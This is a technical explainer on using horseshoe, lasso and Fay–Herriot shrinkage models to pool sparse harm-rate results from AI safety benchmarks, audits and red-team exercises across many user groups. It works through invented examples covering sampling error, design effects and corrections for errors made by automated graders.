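# Horseshoe and Lasso Shrinkage Priors for Pooling Sparse Safety-Evaluation Results

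## Why harm rates for small user groups are hard to estimate

Horseshoe and lasso shrinkage priors are assumptions that statisticians build into a model to estimate many rates at once with little data on each. Both let the model use results from hundreds of groups to estimate each group's rate, while allowing a few groups to differ sharply from the rest. Survey statisticians have used them since 2018 to produce figures for places such as counties. Evaluators of AI systems face a similar problem when they estimate how often a system produces harmful output for each of many kinds of user. They have few test results for each kind, and the results come from several tests that disagree.

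A user group here is a subset of users or uses for which an evaluator wants a separate harm rate, such as Portuguese speakers aged 13 to 17. The harm rate is the share of outputs that count as harmful in a defined population of uses. An evaluation source is a benchmark (a fixed set of test prompts), a red-team exercise (in which testers try to provoke harm) or an audit of real conversations, used to measure that rate. Evaluators need to know whether they can give less weight to a source with unusual results without hiding a real failure, meaning a user group whose true harm rate is well above the common rate.

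A single overall harm rate shows little about a small group, because the group contributes little to it. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) warns that small subgroups may bear harms that random evaluation rarely detects. Evaluators often merge the smallest groups into a category such as "other". According to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), this can leave harms to those groups undiscovered and therefore unaddressed.

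### Two hundred groups with eighty outputs each

In an invented example, an evaluator tests a chatbot on 200 user groups and, in one source, grades 80 outputs for each group, or 16,000 in all. We first assume that every group has the same true harm rate of 0.5%, or one harmful output in 200.

A group's direct estimate is its number of harmful outputs divided by 80, using only that group's own results in one source. With 80 outputs, the estimate can be 0%, 1.25%, 2.5% and so on, but never 0.5%. If the outputs are independent and each has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, the probability of exactly k harmful ones is C(80, k) × 0.005ᵏ × 0.995⁸⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(80, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from 80. For k = 0 this is about 67%, so about 134 of the 200 groups will show no harm.

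At the other end, a group at the common rate has only about a 0.8% chance of showing three or more harms. But among 200 groups, about 1.5 are expected to do so by chance, and the probability that at least one does is about 79%. Such a group's direct estimate will be at least 3.75%, or seven and a half times its true rate. An evaluator who ranks the groups and investigates the worst will probably be investigating a group that ranks worst only by chance.

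The sampling variance, V, measures this noise. It is the variance a direct estimate has because the evaluator tested only a sample. For a rate p and n independent outputs, it equals p(1 − p)/n. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.79 percentage points here, which is larger than the rate itself.

The 134 clean groups are no easier to interpret. After 80 clean outputs, the highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% standard is the solution to (1 − p)⁸⁰ = 0.05, or about 3.7%. The "rule of three", a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of tests, gives 3.75%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same exact bound to published safety tests. Zero harms in 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, still allows a rate of up to 0.57%. The lower end of the interval is often uninformative too. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large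 Language Models* (2026) points out that for rare harms the exact method often returns a lower bound of zero, which holds for any system.

Testers find low but nonzero rates when they look hard enough. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests when they sampled one output for each, and complied at least once with 74% when they sampled 10,000 outputs for each. These figures count requests, not outputs, so they are not harm rates in the sense used here, but they show how much a small sample can miss.

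More testing would solve the problem, but cutting the standard error to 0.1 percentage points takes about 5,000 outputs per group, or roughly a million for the 200 groups. The requirement is likely to be higher, since test prompts often come in families built from one template and outputs within a family tend to be similar. Under the standard correction, given by Kaur, if families have ten outputs each and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the 80 outputs carry about as much information as 42 independent ones.

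Many safety benchmarks do not account for these difficulties. Of the 210 benchmarks reviewed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), 79% reduce safety to pass or fail rates and treat the observed frequency as the true probability.

### False alarms and missed failures

In a variation of this case, five of the 200 groups have a true harm rate of 4%, eight times the common rate, but the evaluator does not know which five. If the evaluator flags every group with three or more harmful outputs, the flags will include, on average, 3.1 of the five and 1.5 of the other 195 groups, so about one flag in three is false. Raising the threshold to four harmful outputs nearly eliminates false alarms, but only two of the five are flagged on average. With a threshold of two, the evaluator flags an average of 4.2 of the five, along with about 12 false alarms.

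No cut-off on the raw counts avoids both false alarms and missed failures. Pooling uses results from other groups or sources to improve the estimate for one group. It reduces false alarms by discounting high counts that chance could easily have produced, but it can also discount high counts caused by real failures, and so hide them. Hiding a real failure is usually the worse error in safety work, because the failure continues to harm people, whereas a false alarm requires another round of testing.

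### Priors, posteriors and shrinkage

The methods examined here are Bayesian, which means they express uncertainty about a harm rate as a probability distribution. The prior is the distribution before the evaluator sees a group's results. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed results under each possible rate, then rescales the product to sum to one. This gives the posterior, which describes what the evaluator should believe about the rate after seeing the data.

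In the invented case, suppose the evaluator knows that 2.5% of groups have a harm rate of 4% and the rest have a rate of 0.5%, but not which groups are which. If a group produces three harmful outputs, that result is about 32 times as probable under the higher rate as under the lower one. The prior odds of the higher rate were 1 to 39, so the odds after the test are about 0.83 to 1, a probability of 45%. Averaging the two rates, weighted by their probabilities after the test, gives a posterior mean of 2.1%. The table repeats the calculation for other counts.

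| Harmful outputs in 80 | Direct estimate | Groups expected if all 200 are at 0.5% | Posterior probability that the rate is 4% | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 134 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1.25% | 54 | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 11 | 9% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 3.75% | 1.4 | 45% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 5% | 0.1 | 87% | 3.6% |

The posterior means are much closer to the common rate than the direct estimates are. Statisticians call this movement shrinkage, even when the estimate goes up, as it does for the groups with no harms. In this example, the estimate for a group with one harm moves almost all the way to the common rate, while the estimate for a group with four moves less than halfway. This difference in shrinkage comes entirely from the prior, which allows for a few groups unlike the others.

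A real analysis lets the rate take any value, not just two, and reports a credible interval, which is a range that contains the true rate with a stated probability, often 95%, given the data, the model and the prior. The prior matters a great deal here. If the evaluator treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before seeing the data, a group with no harms in 80 has a 95% chance of having a rate below 3.6%. This is close to the 3.7% found earlier because the prior adds no information from the other 199 groups.

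An evaluator would also not know in advance that 2.5% of groups have a rate of 4%. A hierarchical model handles this with two levels. On the lower level, each group's results depend on that group's own rate. On the upper level, the group rates come from a shared distribution, whose centre and spread the model estimates from all the groups together. The 16,000 outputs are plenty for estimating the centre. If all 200 groups share one rate, the standard error of its estimate is about 0.06 percentage points. The model's estimate of each group's rate is called a pooled estimate.

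A direct estimate from a random sample is right on average, but it varies widely from one sample to the next. Pooling reduces this variation but biases the estimate for any group that really is different. Suppose the evaluator moves every direct estimate 90% of the way toward 0.5%. For an ordinary group, the standard error falls from 0.79 to 0.08 percentage points. For a group with a true rate of 4%, however, the pooled estimate will average 0.85%, a rate that few readers of a safety report would notice.

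In 1956, the statistician Charles Stein proved that when someone estimates three or more means together, a shrinkage estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the separate sample means. Datta and Ghosh (2012), in *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation*, trace much of the later work to that result. But Stein's result applies only to the total error, so a method can reduce that total while giving poor estimates for the few groups that matter most.

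### The same problem in counties and surveys

Statisticians first studied this problem in small-area estimation. National surveys are designed to be accurate for a country or a state, but officials also need figures for counties or school districts. As Datta and Ghosh explain, they have to get these from the same data because there is no money for another survey. In the early 1990s the US Congress passed a law requiring poverty estimates for such areas at least every two years. Direct estimates from a few respondents per area are too erratic, so statisticians "borrow strength" by also using data from similar areas. The usual starting point is still the model that Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published in 1979 to estimate income in places with fewer than 1,000 people.

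An "area" need not be a place. The field also covers groups defined by age, sex or other characteristics, and *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) includes intersections of places and groups in its definition. The terms therefore carry over with little strain:

| Small-area estimation | Safety evaluation |
|---|---|
| Area, such as a county | User group |
| Survey or administrative data source | Evaluation source |
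| Share of residents with some characteristic | Harm rate |
| Survey's own figure for one area | Direct estimate |
| Squared standard error of that figure | Sampling variance (V) |

In the usual small-area models, a single variance governs how strongly every area's estimate moves towards the centre, as *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* notes, so an exceptional county is pooled as strongly as an ordinary one with equally precise data. This weakness bears directly on safety. In 2018, Tang, Ghosh and colleagues addressed it in *Modeling Random Effects Using Global–Local Shrinkage Priors in Small Area Estimation*. Global-local priors, which include the horseshoe and the lasso, combine an overall pooling strength with a separate adjustment for each area.

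Their model took data from one source. Cahoy and Sedransk (2025), in *Improved small area inference from data integration using global-local priors*, extended it to several sources. They used a telephone survey and a US Census Bureau program to estimate the share of adults without health insurance in 62 Florida counties. The extended model adjusts for sources as well as counties, as an evaluator with a benchmark, a red-team exercise and an audit would need to do.

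The comparison is imperfect because the Florida estimates lie roughly between 10% and 40%, far above the 0.5% in the invented case. The model also assumes that each direct estimate is normally distributed around the true value, which is a poor description of the invented case, where the estimate is exactly zero two times out of three.

### What evaluators of AI have tried so far

Hierarchical models are used in AI evaluation, but not widely. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested HiBayES, a Bayesian framework of this kind, on language-model results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommended a related class of models in February 2026, and its *New Report* describes them as established in other fields "yet not commonly employed among AI evaluators". *SureMap*, a method for estimating performance in small subgroups, can also use results from other customers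 of the same AI system, a task fairly similar to combining data from several sources.

The nearest published use is *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026), which applies small-area estimation to AI systems. It estimates one model's accuracy on 34 types of task from about 27 graded answers per type, and users' satisfaction for 63 combinations of model and conversation type. The best method cut the typical error in the accuracy estimates from 8.2 to 5.9 percentage points. Most of the gain came from extra data, such as how often earlier models had answered the same questions correctly. Pooling towards a common mean with no other information barely improved on the direct estimates.

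That result should lower expectations, but it may understate how much pooling can help with harm rates. Accuracy probably differs a lot between types of task, so a common mean is a poor guide to any one of them, but it is a good guide to most groups when most have nearly the same low harm rate. Kawano and colleagues suggest that pooling may be more useful for rare outcomes, though they did not test it on any. They also used a single source and a normal distribution for the differences between groups.

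As of December 2026, repeated searches of preprints and the wider web have found no published application of the several-source model to AI safety results, so the argument for using it there has to rest on statistical theory, simulation and comparable cases such as the Florida counties. Outsiders would also struggle to try it on the leading developers' own figures. In nine public safety disclosures, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both harmful results and tests.

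## Preparing results from different sources

Pooling works only when all the numbers measure the same thing. If one source gives the share of attacks that succeeded and another gives the share of harmful replies in everyday chats, their average measures neither rate. Before pooling, the evaluator has to decide what counts as harm, which user groups to compare and which population of uses the harm rate refers to.

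### Defining the target rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine attack success rates, the usual output of a red-team exercise. They argue that testers must first state the criterion for success, the distribution of harmful requests and the conditions under which attackers work. Published tests often define the criterion loosely. One set of 160 "harmful" prompts included ten that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a helpful answer would clearly break the rules for only one of the ten, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

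Results also depend on the number of attempts per request. If a request has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful answer on each try, the chance of at least one in 392 tries is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that set a best-of-392 rate for one attack against a single-try rate for another. In their own test, they ran each of the 160 prompts 50 times without an attack, at a setting that makes outputs more random. Llama 2 7B complied at least once with 83% of the prompts. The creators of the prompts, using a different grader, had reported 31% from one try each.

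The target rate is the probability that one output meets a written definition of harm when the request is drawn at random from the group's ordinary use.

The evaluator should also fix the groups before seeing any results. Kaur recommends that testers register their harm categories, sampling plan and decision rules in advance, and the same reasoning applies to user groups. In the invented example, chance alone produced about 1.5 alarming groups among the 200. An evaluator who divides the same 16,000 outputs in ten ways has 2,000 groups and can expect about 15 alarming ones by chance. Selecting the alarming groups afterwards also misleads the pooling model, which uses the groups to estimate how much harm rates vary. If an unplanned group looks alarming, the evaluator should test it again with new outputs.

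### Matching each source to ordinary use

An audit that samples conversations at random from ordinary use estimates the target rate directly, but a benchmark usually does not. Kaur compared two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Harm may occur on requests that a benchmark leaves out, so a clean benchmark result puts no upper limit on harm in ordinary use unless the evaluator assumes some link between the two.

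Reweighting can sometimes supply that link. The evaluator sorts requests into types, finds the source's harm rate r for each type, and averages these rates using each type's share w of the group's ordinary use:

target rate = Σ w × r, with V = Σ w² × r(1 − r)/n

where n is the number of outputs of that type. Suppose half of a benchmark's prompts ask for something dangerous, compared with 5% of requests in ordinary use. The system's harm rate is 6% on dangerous requests and 0.2% on the rest. The benchmark's raw rate will be about 3.1%, but the reweighted rate is 0.05 × 6% + 0.95 × 0.2%, or 0.49%. With 40 prompts of each type, the standard error is 0.70 percentage points. That is slightly better than the 0.78 points from 80 requests taken at random, because the benchmark has more of the requests that cause most of the harm.

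For this reweighting to work, the evaluator must know each group's share, and the source must include every type of request that matters. The hardest condition to meet is that the source's prompts must also behave like real requests of the same type. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword harmful queries in 25 ordinary ways. For one query about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. Sorting prompts by topic does not correct for such differences in wording. The evaluator can check for problems by comparing the reweighted benchmark with the audit in the few groups large enough to give a precise figure in both.

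Results from an adaptive red-team exercise should not be included in this pool. A tester who changes each prompt in response to the last answer is not sampling from a population, so there are no shares to reweight by. Kaur counts such a campaign as a single trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. If the red team ran a fixed set of attacks in the same way on every group, the evaluator can pool those results separately to estimate the success rate of those attacks.

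A report should list any red-team result left out of the pool next to the group's pooled rate, so that readers don't overlook it when the average is low. If testers can reproduce a harmful output, the system is capable of producing it, no matter how many clean outputs it also produces.

### Repeated samples of one prompt

Evaluators often collect several outputs for each prompt, and these resemble each other just as outputs from one family of prompts do. The correction applied earlier to such families is called the design effect, and it works here too:

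DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of outputs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between two outputs from the same prompt. The effective sample size is n/DEFF, and V becomes DEFF × p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is therefore multiplied by the square root of DEFF.

*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, ran each prompt 20 times and found a correlation (ρ) of 0.258 between runs of the same prompt. The design effect was 5.90, so 2,400 outputs were equivalent to only 407 independent ones. If our evaluator had obtained a group's 80 outputs by running four prompts 20 times each, with the same correlation, they would be equivalent to about 14 independent outputs. The standard error at a 0.5% harm rate would rise from 0.79 to 1.9 percentage points. Running the four prompts more often would hardly help, since the effective sample size can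 never exceed 4/ρ, or about 16. Running 80 different prompts once each would give an effective sample size of 80 from the same number of outputs.

This correction assumes that the evaluator wants a rate for the wider population of similar requests. NIST distinguishes that rate from performance on a benchmark's fixed questions, where the choice of questions adds no uncertainty. The wider population is the right target for measuring harm in ordinary use.

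Reports also need to state what they are counting. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts drew an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five answers per prompt, or 1,640 in all. Readers can calculate a rate per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%, but not the rate per answer, which is closer to what users experience.

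When every group is tested with the same prompts, perhaps in translation, a prompt that often elicits harmful responses will raise the harm rate in many groups at once. Sharing prompts makes comparisons between groups more precise, but it also violates the assumption in most pooling models that the groups' errors are independent.

### Correcting for grader errors

Large evaluations usually rely on an automated grader, typically another language model, to decide which outputs are harmful. The grader's sensitivity, s, is the share of harmful outputs that it flags. Its false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. If the true harm rate is p, the expected share of flagged outputs is

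q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If 0.5% of outputs are harmful, a grader with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate flags about 1.45% of outputs (0.45% true positives plus 0.995% false positives). That is nearly three times the true rate, and only about 31% of the flagged outputs are harmful. The same grader would look excellent on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs.

Solving the equation for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

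p = (q − f)/(s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this correction to language-model graders. The correction removes the bias on average but makes the estimate less precise. If the evaluator knows s and f exactly, the variance V is q(1 − q)/n divided by (s − f)². For a group with 80 outputs, the standard error is 1.50 percentage points after correction, compared with 0.79 for a perfect grader. Matching the perfect grader's precision would take 3.6 times as many outputs. V grows quickly as s and f get closer, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when they are close.

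In practice the evaluator has to estimate s and f from outputs that humans have also labelled. For independent samples, the usual large-sample approximation is then

V ≈ [q(1 − q)/n + p² × Var(s) + (1 − p)² × Var(f)]/(s − f)²

When harm is rare, p² is tiny, so errors in the sensitivity matter little, but errors in the false-positive rate f matter a great deal. If the evaluator estimates f from 500 harmless outputs, that alone adds a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, as large as the harm rate itself. All groups scored by the same grader share this error, so pooling 200 groups does not reduce it. Lowering it to 0.1 points would take about 12,400 human-labeled harmless outputs.

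The correction can also give impossible results. In the invented case, about 31% of ordinary groups will have no flags, and their corrected harm rate will be −1.1%. In a real evaluation, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of the four corrected rates for one catalogue fell below zero because the estimate of the grader's false-positive rate was based on only three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative results to zero. That may be reasonable for a single published figure, but doing it before pooling would raise the average corrected rate in the invented case from 0.5% to about 0.85%. A better approach is to keep the negative values, or to put the equation for q into the model and fit it to the counts of flags.

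The formula also cannot recover harm that the grader misses entirely. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch in which an automated grader flagged nothing, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

The greatest danger for comparisons between groups is a grader whose accuracy varies between them. Suppose the grader catches 90% of harmful outputs in both English and Portuguese, but its false-positive rate is 1% in English and 3% in Portuguese. If the true harm rate is 0.5% in both, an evaluator who applies the English correction to both will estimate 2.7% for the Portuguese speakers and may report a failure that does not exist. The same correction can also hide a real failure. If the false-positive rate is 1% in both languages but the grader catches only 30% of harmful outputs in Portuguese, a Portuguese-speaking group with a true rate of 4% will appear to have a rate of about 1.3%.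 No pooling model can detect either error from the flags alone. The evaluator needs human labels from each language, or at least from each set of groups where the grader may behave differently.

Repeated ratings from the same grader are a poor substitute for independent ratings. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) collected 52,500 judgments from seven open-weight models that checked answers to reasoning questions. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten ratings of one answer by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. Repeated ratings should never count as extra outputs. Different graders may also make the same mistakes.

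### Adding human labels

When harm is rare, the simplest remedy is for people to check every flagged output. In the invented example, the grader will flag about 231 of the 16,000 outputs, of which about 72 will be harmful. Checking them all removes the false positives, which are the main source of noise. Dividing the share of outputs confirmed as harmful by the grader's sensitivity then gives an estimate for each group with a standard error of 0.83 percentage points, down from 1.50 and close to the 0.79 of a perfect grader. Reviewers also need to check a random sample of unflagged outputs, especially in groups where the grader's sensitivity is in doubt.

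More general methods combine a small human-labelled sample with a large automated one. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts with the grader's flag rate on all outputs. It then subtracts the gap between the grader's rate and the human rate on the outputs that people also labelled. A refinement called PPI++ uses only part of the grader's information:

estimate = H + λ(A − B)

H is the human rate in the labelled sample, A is the grader's flag rate on all outputs and B is its flag rate on the labelled sample. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader.

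For rare harms, ordinary PPI can be less precise than ignoring the grader. In the invented case, with 1,000 human labels from a very large graded set, the standard error is 0.22 percentage points using the human labels alone and 0.32 points using ordinary PPI, because the grader's false positives outnumber the real harms. The best value of λ, about 0.3, lowers the standard error modestly, to 0.19 points.

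The same weakness affects how many human reviews an evaluator can save. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives a formula based on R², the share of the variation in human labels that the automated ratings predict. If R² is 0.70, an evaluator can get the same precision from 65 human reviews and 2,000 automated ratings as from 200 human reviews alone. In our example R² is only about 0.28, so the evaluator needs 149 human reviews instead of 65. Kim's method also lets reviewers sample some outputs more heavily than others if they know the sampling probabilities, so they can validly check every flag but only a fraction of the rest.

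*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the harm rate and the grader's error rates together. It uses human labels to set a plausible range for each error rate and keeps the estimates within that range. This adds a little bias but reduces variance. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower than that of the strongest baseline when outputs were also grouped by the grader's confidence. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

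### A horseshoe prior on the grader's error

*FAB-PPI* (Cortinovis and Caron, 2025) adds a horseshoe prior to PPI, placing it on the gap between the automated and human labels rather than on differences between user groups. The prior puts much of its probability close to zero but still allows for very large gaps. When the measured gap is small, the method shrinks it towards zero and usually gives a narrower interval than standard PPI. When the gap is large, the result reverts to that of standard PPI.

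A normal prior does not have this safeguard. Cortinovis and Caron ran simulations with 200 human labels and increasingly biased predictions. The intervals kept widening with a normal prior, while with the horseshoe they widened at first and then returned to the standard width. On a genetics dataset with heavily biased predictions, the normal prior gave much larger errors than PPI, and the horseshoe matched PPI. On census data with moderate bias, both priors did worse than PPI for one of two quantities when there were few labels, though the horseshoe recovered as labels were added. Cortinovis and Caron note that the Laplace prior, the usual form of the lasso prior, does not offer the same guarantee as the horseshoe.

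This is encouraging for the wider idea that a model can give weight to a source when it agrees with better evidence and discount it when it does not. But the method needs care when harm is rare. The gap in the invented example is about 0.95 percentage points, nearly twice the true harm rate. Suppose people label 80 of a very large set of graded outputs and happen to measure this gap exactly. Its standard error is 1.14 points, so the prior treats it as probable noise and shrinks it by about 64%. The estimated harm rate is then about 1.1%, more than double the true rate. Centring the prior on the grader's known bias would avoid much of this problem. The method's guarantees also depend on large samples, and 80 outputs will often contain no harmful ones.

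### Rare-event sampling

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that the number of labelled runs needed for a given relative precision is inversely proportional to the failure rate. Its alternative is to measure failures in conditions where they are common and use the results to estimate the failure rate in conditions where they are rare.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate a model's harm rate on a given prompt. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produces harmful outputs more often. They then sample from the unsafe version and weight each harmful output by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. The average is an unbiased estimate of the original model's harm rate, as long as the unsafe version can produce every output that the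 original can. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. They pause it partway through its answers and use more of the remaining sampling budget on those that seem likely to turn harmful, with weights that keep the estimate unbiased. For one prompt with a rate of about 1 in 80,000, the better versions of their method were about twice as efficient as direct sampling. On three harmful requests to Llama 8B, their method's errors were 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues. This small test suggests that the savings depend on the task. The samples also remain usable if the definition of harm later broadens, whereas samples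 from an unsafe version of the model may miss the newly included outputs.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that, in tests on very small models, some methods return zero for the rarest events and others overestimate them. A method that overestimates may be preferable when missing a failure is the worse mistake. Both Angell's method and the best version of Liu's need access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of commercial systems rarely have.

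More importantly, these rare-event methods estimate the harm rate for one prompt, while a group's rate depends on many prompts. Even if the evaluator knew the exact rate for each of 80 prompts, a correlation of 0.258 between outputs from the same prompt would make those rates only as informative as about 310 independent outputs. Grader errors also become more serious when harm is rare. In direct testing at a true rate of 1 in 10,000, fewer than 1 in 100 of our example grader's flags would be correct. A rare-event estimate can be pooled if it covers a random sample of the group's requests and V is calculated from the variation between prompts.

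### Building the input table

This preparation produces a table with one row for each combination of group and source. In the invented example below, both sources sample ordinary use, the grader has the error rates given earlier, and outputs from the same prompt or conversation have a correlation of 0.258. With k flags among n outputs, the direct estimate is y = (k/n − f)/(s − f), and V = DEFF × (k/n)(1 − k/n)/[n(s − f)²].

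| User group | Source | Prompts or conversations × outputs each | Flags | DEFF | y | Standard error (√V), percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese speakers, 13–17 | Benchmark | 80 × 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 3.1% | 2.4 |
| Portuguese speakers, 13–17 | Audit | 40 × 2 | 1 | 1.26 | 0.3% | 1.6 |
| Portuguese speakers, 18 and over | Benchmark | 80 × 1 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.1% | 0 |
| Portuguese speakers, 18 and over | Audit | 20 × 4 | 2 | 1.77 | 1.7% | 2.6 |

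The two estimates for the teenagers differ by 2.8 percentage points, which is about the standard error of the difference, so they give no reason to distrust either source. The zero in the third row is an artefact of the formula, and using it unchanged in a model would mean treating −1.1% as an exact measurement.

The evaluator should keep the counts in the table as well as y and V, in order to recalculate every row when better estimates of the grader's errors arrive and to fit models that use counts directly. The uncertainty in s and f should have its own entry for each grader, because adding it to V in every row would wrongly treat one shared error as hundreds of separate ones.

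## Ordinary partial pooling as the baseline

The input table lists a direct estimate and a sampling variance for each group in each source. The usual way to pool these within a single source is the model that Fay and Herriot devised to estimate incomes in small towns. The horseshoe and lasso priors are worth using only if they improve on it. Fay and Herriot found that the model's estimates had a smaller average error than either the census sample figures or county averages. The US Census Bureau then used the estimates to update the income figures for a federal revenue-sharing programme.

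### The Fay–Herriot model

The model has two equations for each group:

y = θ + e, where e has variance V

θ = m + u, where u has variance A

Here y is the direct estimate, θ is the group's true harm rate and e is the sampling error. A regression predicts the rate m from the group's characteristics, and the group effect u is the difference between θ and m. If the evaluator uses no characteristics, m is the common rate. Both e and u are normally distributed with mean zero, and u has the same variance A in every group.

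The second equation serves as the prior for θ. Multiplying it by the probability of y gives a posterior proportional to

exp[−(y − θ)²/2V − (θ − m)²/2A]

This curve peaks where (y − θ)/V = (θ − m)/A. Solving for θ gives the pooled estimate:

pooled estimate = m + A/(A + V) × (y − m)

The posterior is normal, so its peak is also its mean, and its variance is AV/(A + V). The weight on the direct estimate, A/(A + V), is close to 1 when groups differ a lot or have plenty of data, and close to 0 when they are alike or the data are noisy. The shrinkage coefficient κ is the remaining weight, V/(A + V).

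A group with 3 harmful outputs in 80 has a direct estimate of 3.75%. The common rate is 0.5%, and the standard error (√V) is 0.79 percentage points. With A set to a quarter of V, true rates have a standard deviation of about 0.39 points around the common rate. The weight is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, and the pooled estimate is 0.5% + 0.2 × 3.25%, or 1.15%. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.46% to 1.84%. Under the two-rate prior used earlier, the same group had a 45% chance of a true rate of 4%, which is far outside this interval.

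If the evaluator had graded 800 outputs and found 30 harmful, the direct estimate would still be 3.75%, but V would be a tenth as large. The weight would therefore rise to 0.71 and the pooled estimate to 2.8%.

### Setting the two variances

The obvious choice for V, y(1 − y)/n, works badly for rare harms. As in the input table, a group with no flagged outputs would have a V of zero, and the model would not pool it. The model would also give a group's result less weight the more harm the evaluator found. A group with three harmful outputs would have a standard error of 2.1 points, and with A unchanged its pooled estimate would drop to 0.6%.

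A better approach is to estimate a single per-output variance from all the groups together and divide it by each group's n. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* does this and compares the results on hospital data. Intervals based on the shared variance contained the truth about as often as they should, while intervals based on each group's own variance contained it much too rarely. However, the shared variance is too small for a group with a real failure. At a true rate of 4%, the standard error with 80 outputs is 2.2 points, but the shared variance gives 0.79.

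The evaluator also has to find A. On average, the squared distance between y and m should equal A + V, so a simple estimate is

A = the average of (y − m)² − V across groups, or zero if this is negative

Plugging this estimate into the formula for the weight is called empirical Bayes. In the version of the invented case where five of the 200 groups have a 4% harm rate, the estimate of A will be about 0.4V. The weight is then 0.29, and a group with three harmful outputs has a pooled estimate of 1.5%.

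Empirical Bayes treats the estimated A as if it were known exactly. The weakness is clearest when the estimate is zero, because every group then gets the rate m with no uncertainty about its group effect. With 20 groups and normally distributed group estimates, A would be estimated as zero about 29% of the time even if it were really V/4.

A fully Bayesian analysis puts priors on A and the common rate, then averages over their plausible values. This average rarely has a simple formula, so software uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws thousands of combinations of A, the common rate and the group rates in proportion to their posterior probability. According to *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing*, the resulting intervals are generally better calibrated than those from empirical Bayes, meaning that a 95% interval contains the truth closer to 95% of the time. The choice between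 the two methods matters most when there are few groups, because the data then provide little information about A.

### Adding what is known about the groups

A regression on group characteristics, or covariates, gives each group's estimate a more suitable value to shrink towards. Suppose harmful outputs are more common in languages with little training data, and the regression predicts a rate of 1.5% for these groups. With A and V as in the first example, such a group with three harmful outputs would have a pooled estimate of 1.95% instead of 1.15%.

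But covariates can also make it harder to see a failure that they do not predict. They reduce A by explaining some of the differences between groups. If they explain half of that variance, A falls from V/4 to V/8 and the weight falls from 0.2 to 0.11. When a group fails for an unrelated reason, such as a broken safety filter in one regional version of the product, pooling then moves its estimate 89% of the way to the predicted rate, compared with 80% without the covariates.

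Covariates are especially useful when groups are defined by combinations of attributes. If the groups combine language and age band, for example, an evaluator can include a term for each language and each age band. The estimate for Portuguese-speaking teenagers then draws on data from other Portuguese speakers and other teenagers, and the group effect accounts for anything specific to the combination.

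*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* instead fits a model with a term for every attribute value and every individual group, using a penalty on the sum of the terms' absolute sizes. The lasso prior takes its name from this penalty, called the lasso. With no penalty, the method returns the direct estimates, and with a very large one, it gives every group the same value. The evaluator chooses a penalty between these extremes by testing how well the model fitted with each candidate predicts held-out data.

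The 2024 study tested the method on a model that predicts which diabetes patients will soon return to hospital. Each evaluation sample held 5,000 admissions, divided into 32 groups by race, age and sex. Nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 members, and only six patients were Hispanic women over 80. Structured regression, empirical Bayes and a version of Stein's estimator had similar errors, all well below those of the direct estimates. Structured regression tended to do best in small groups, and its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the direct ones without losing coverage.

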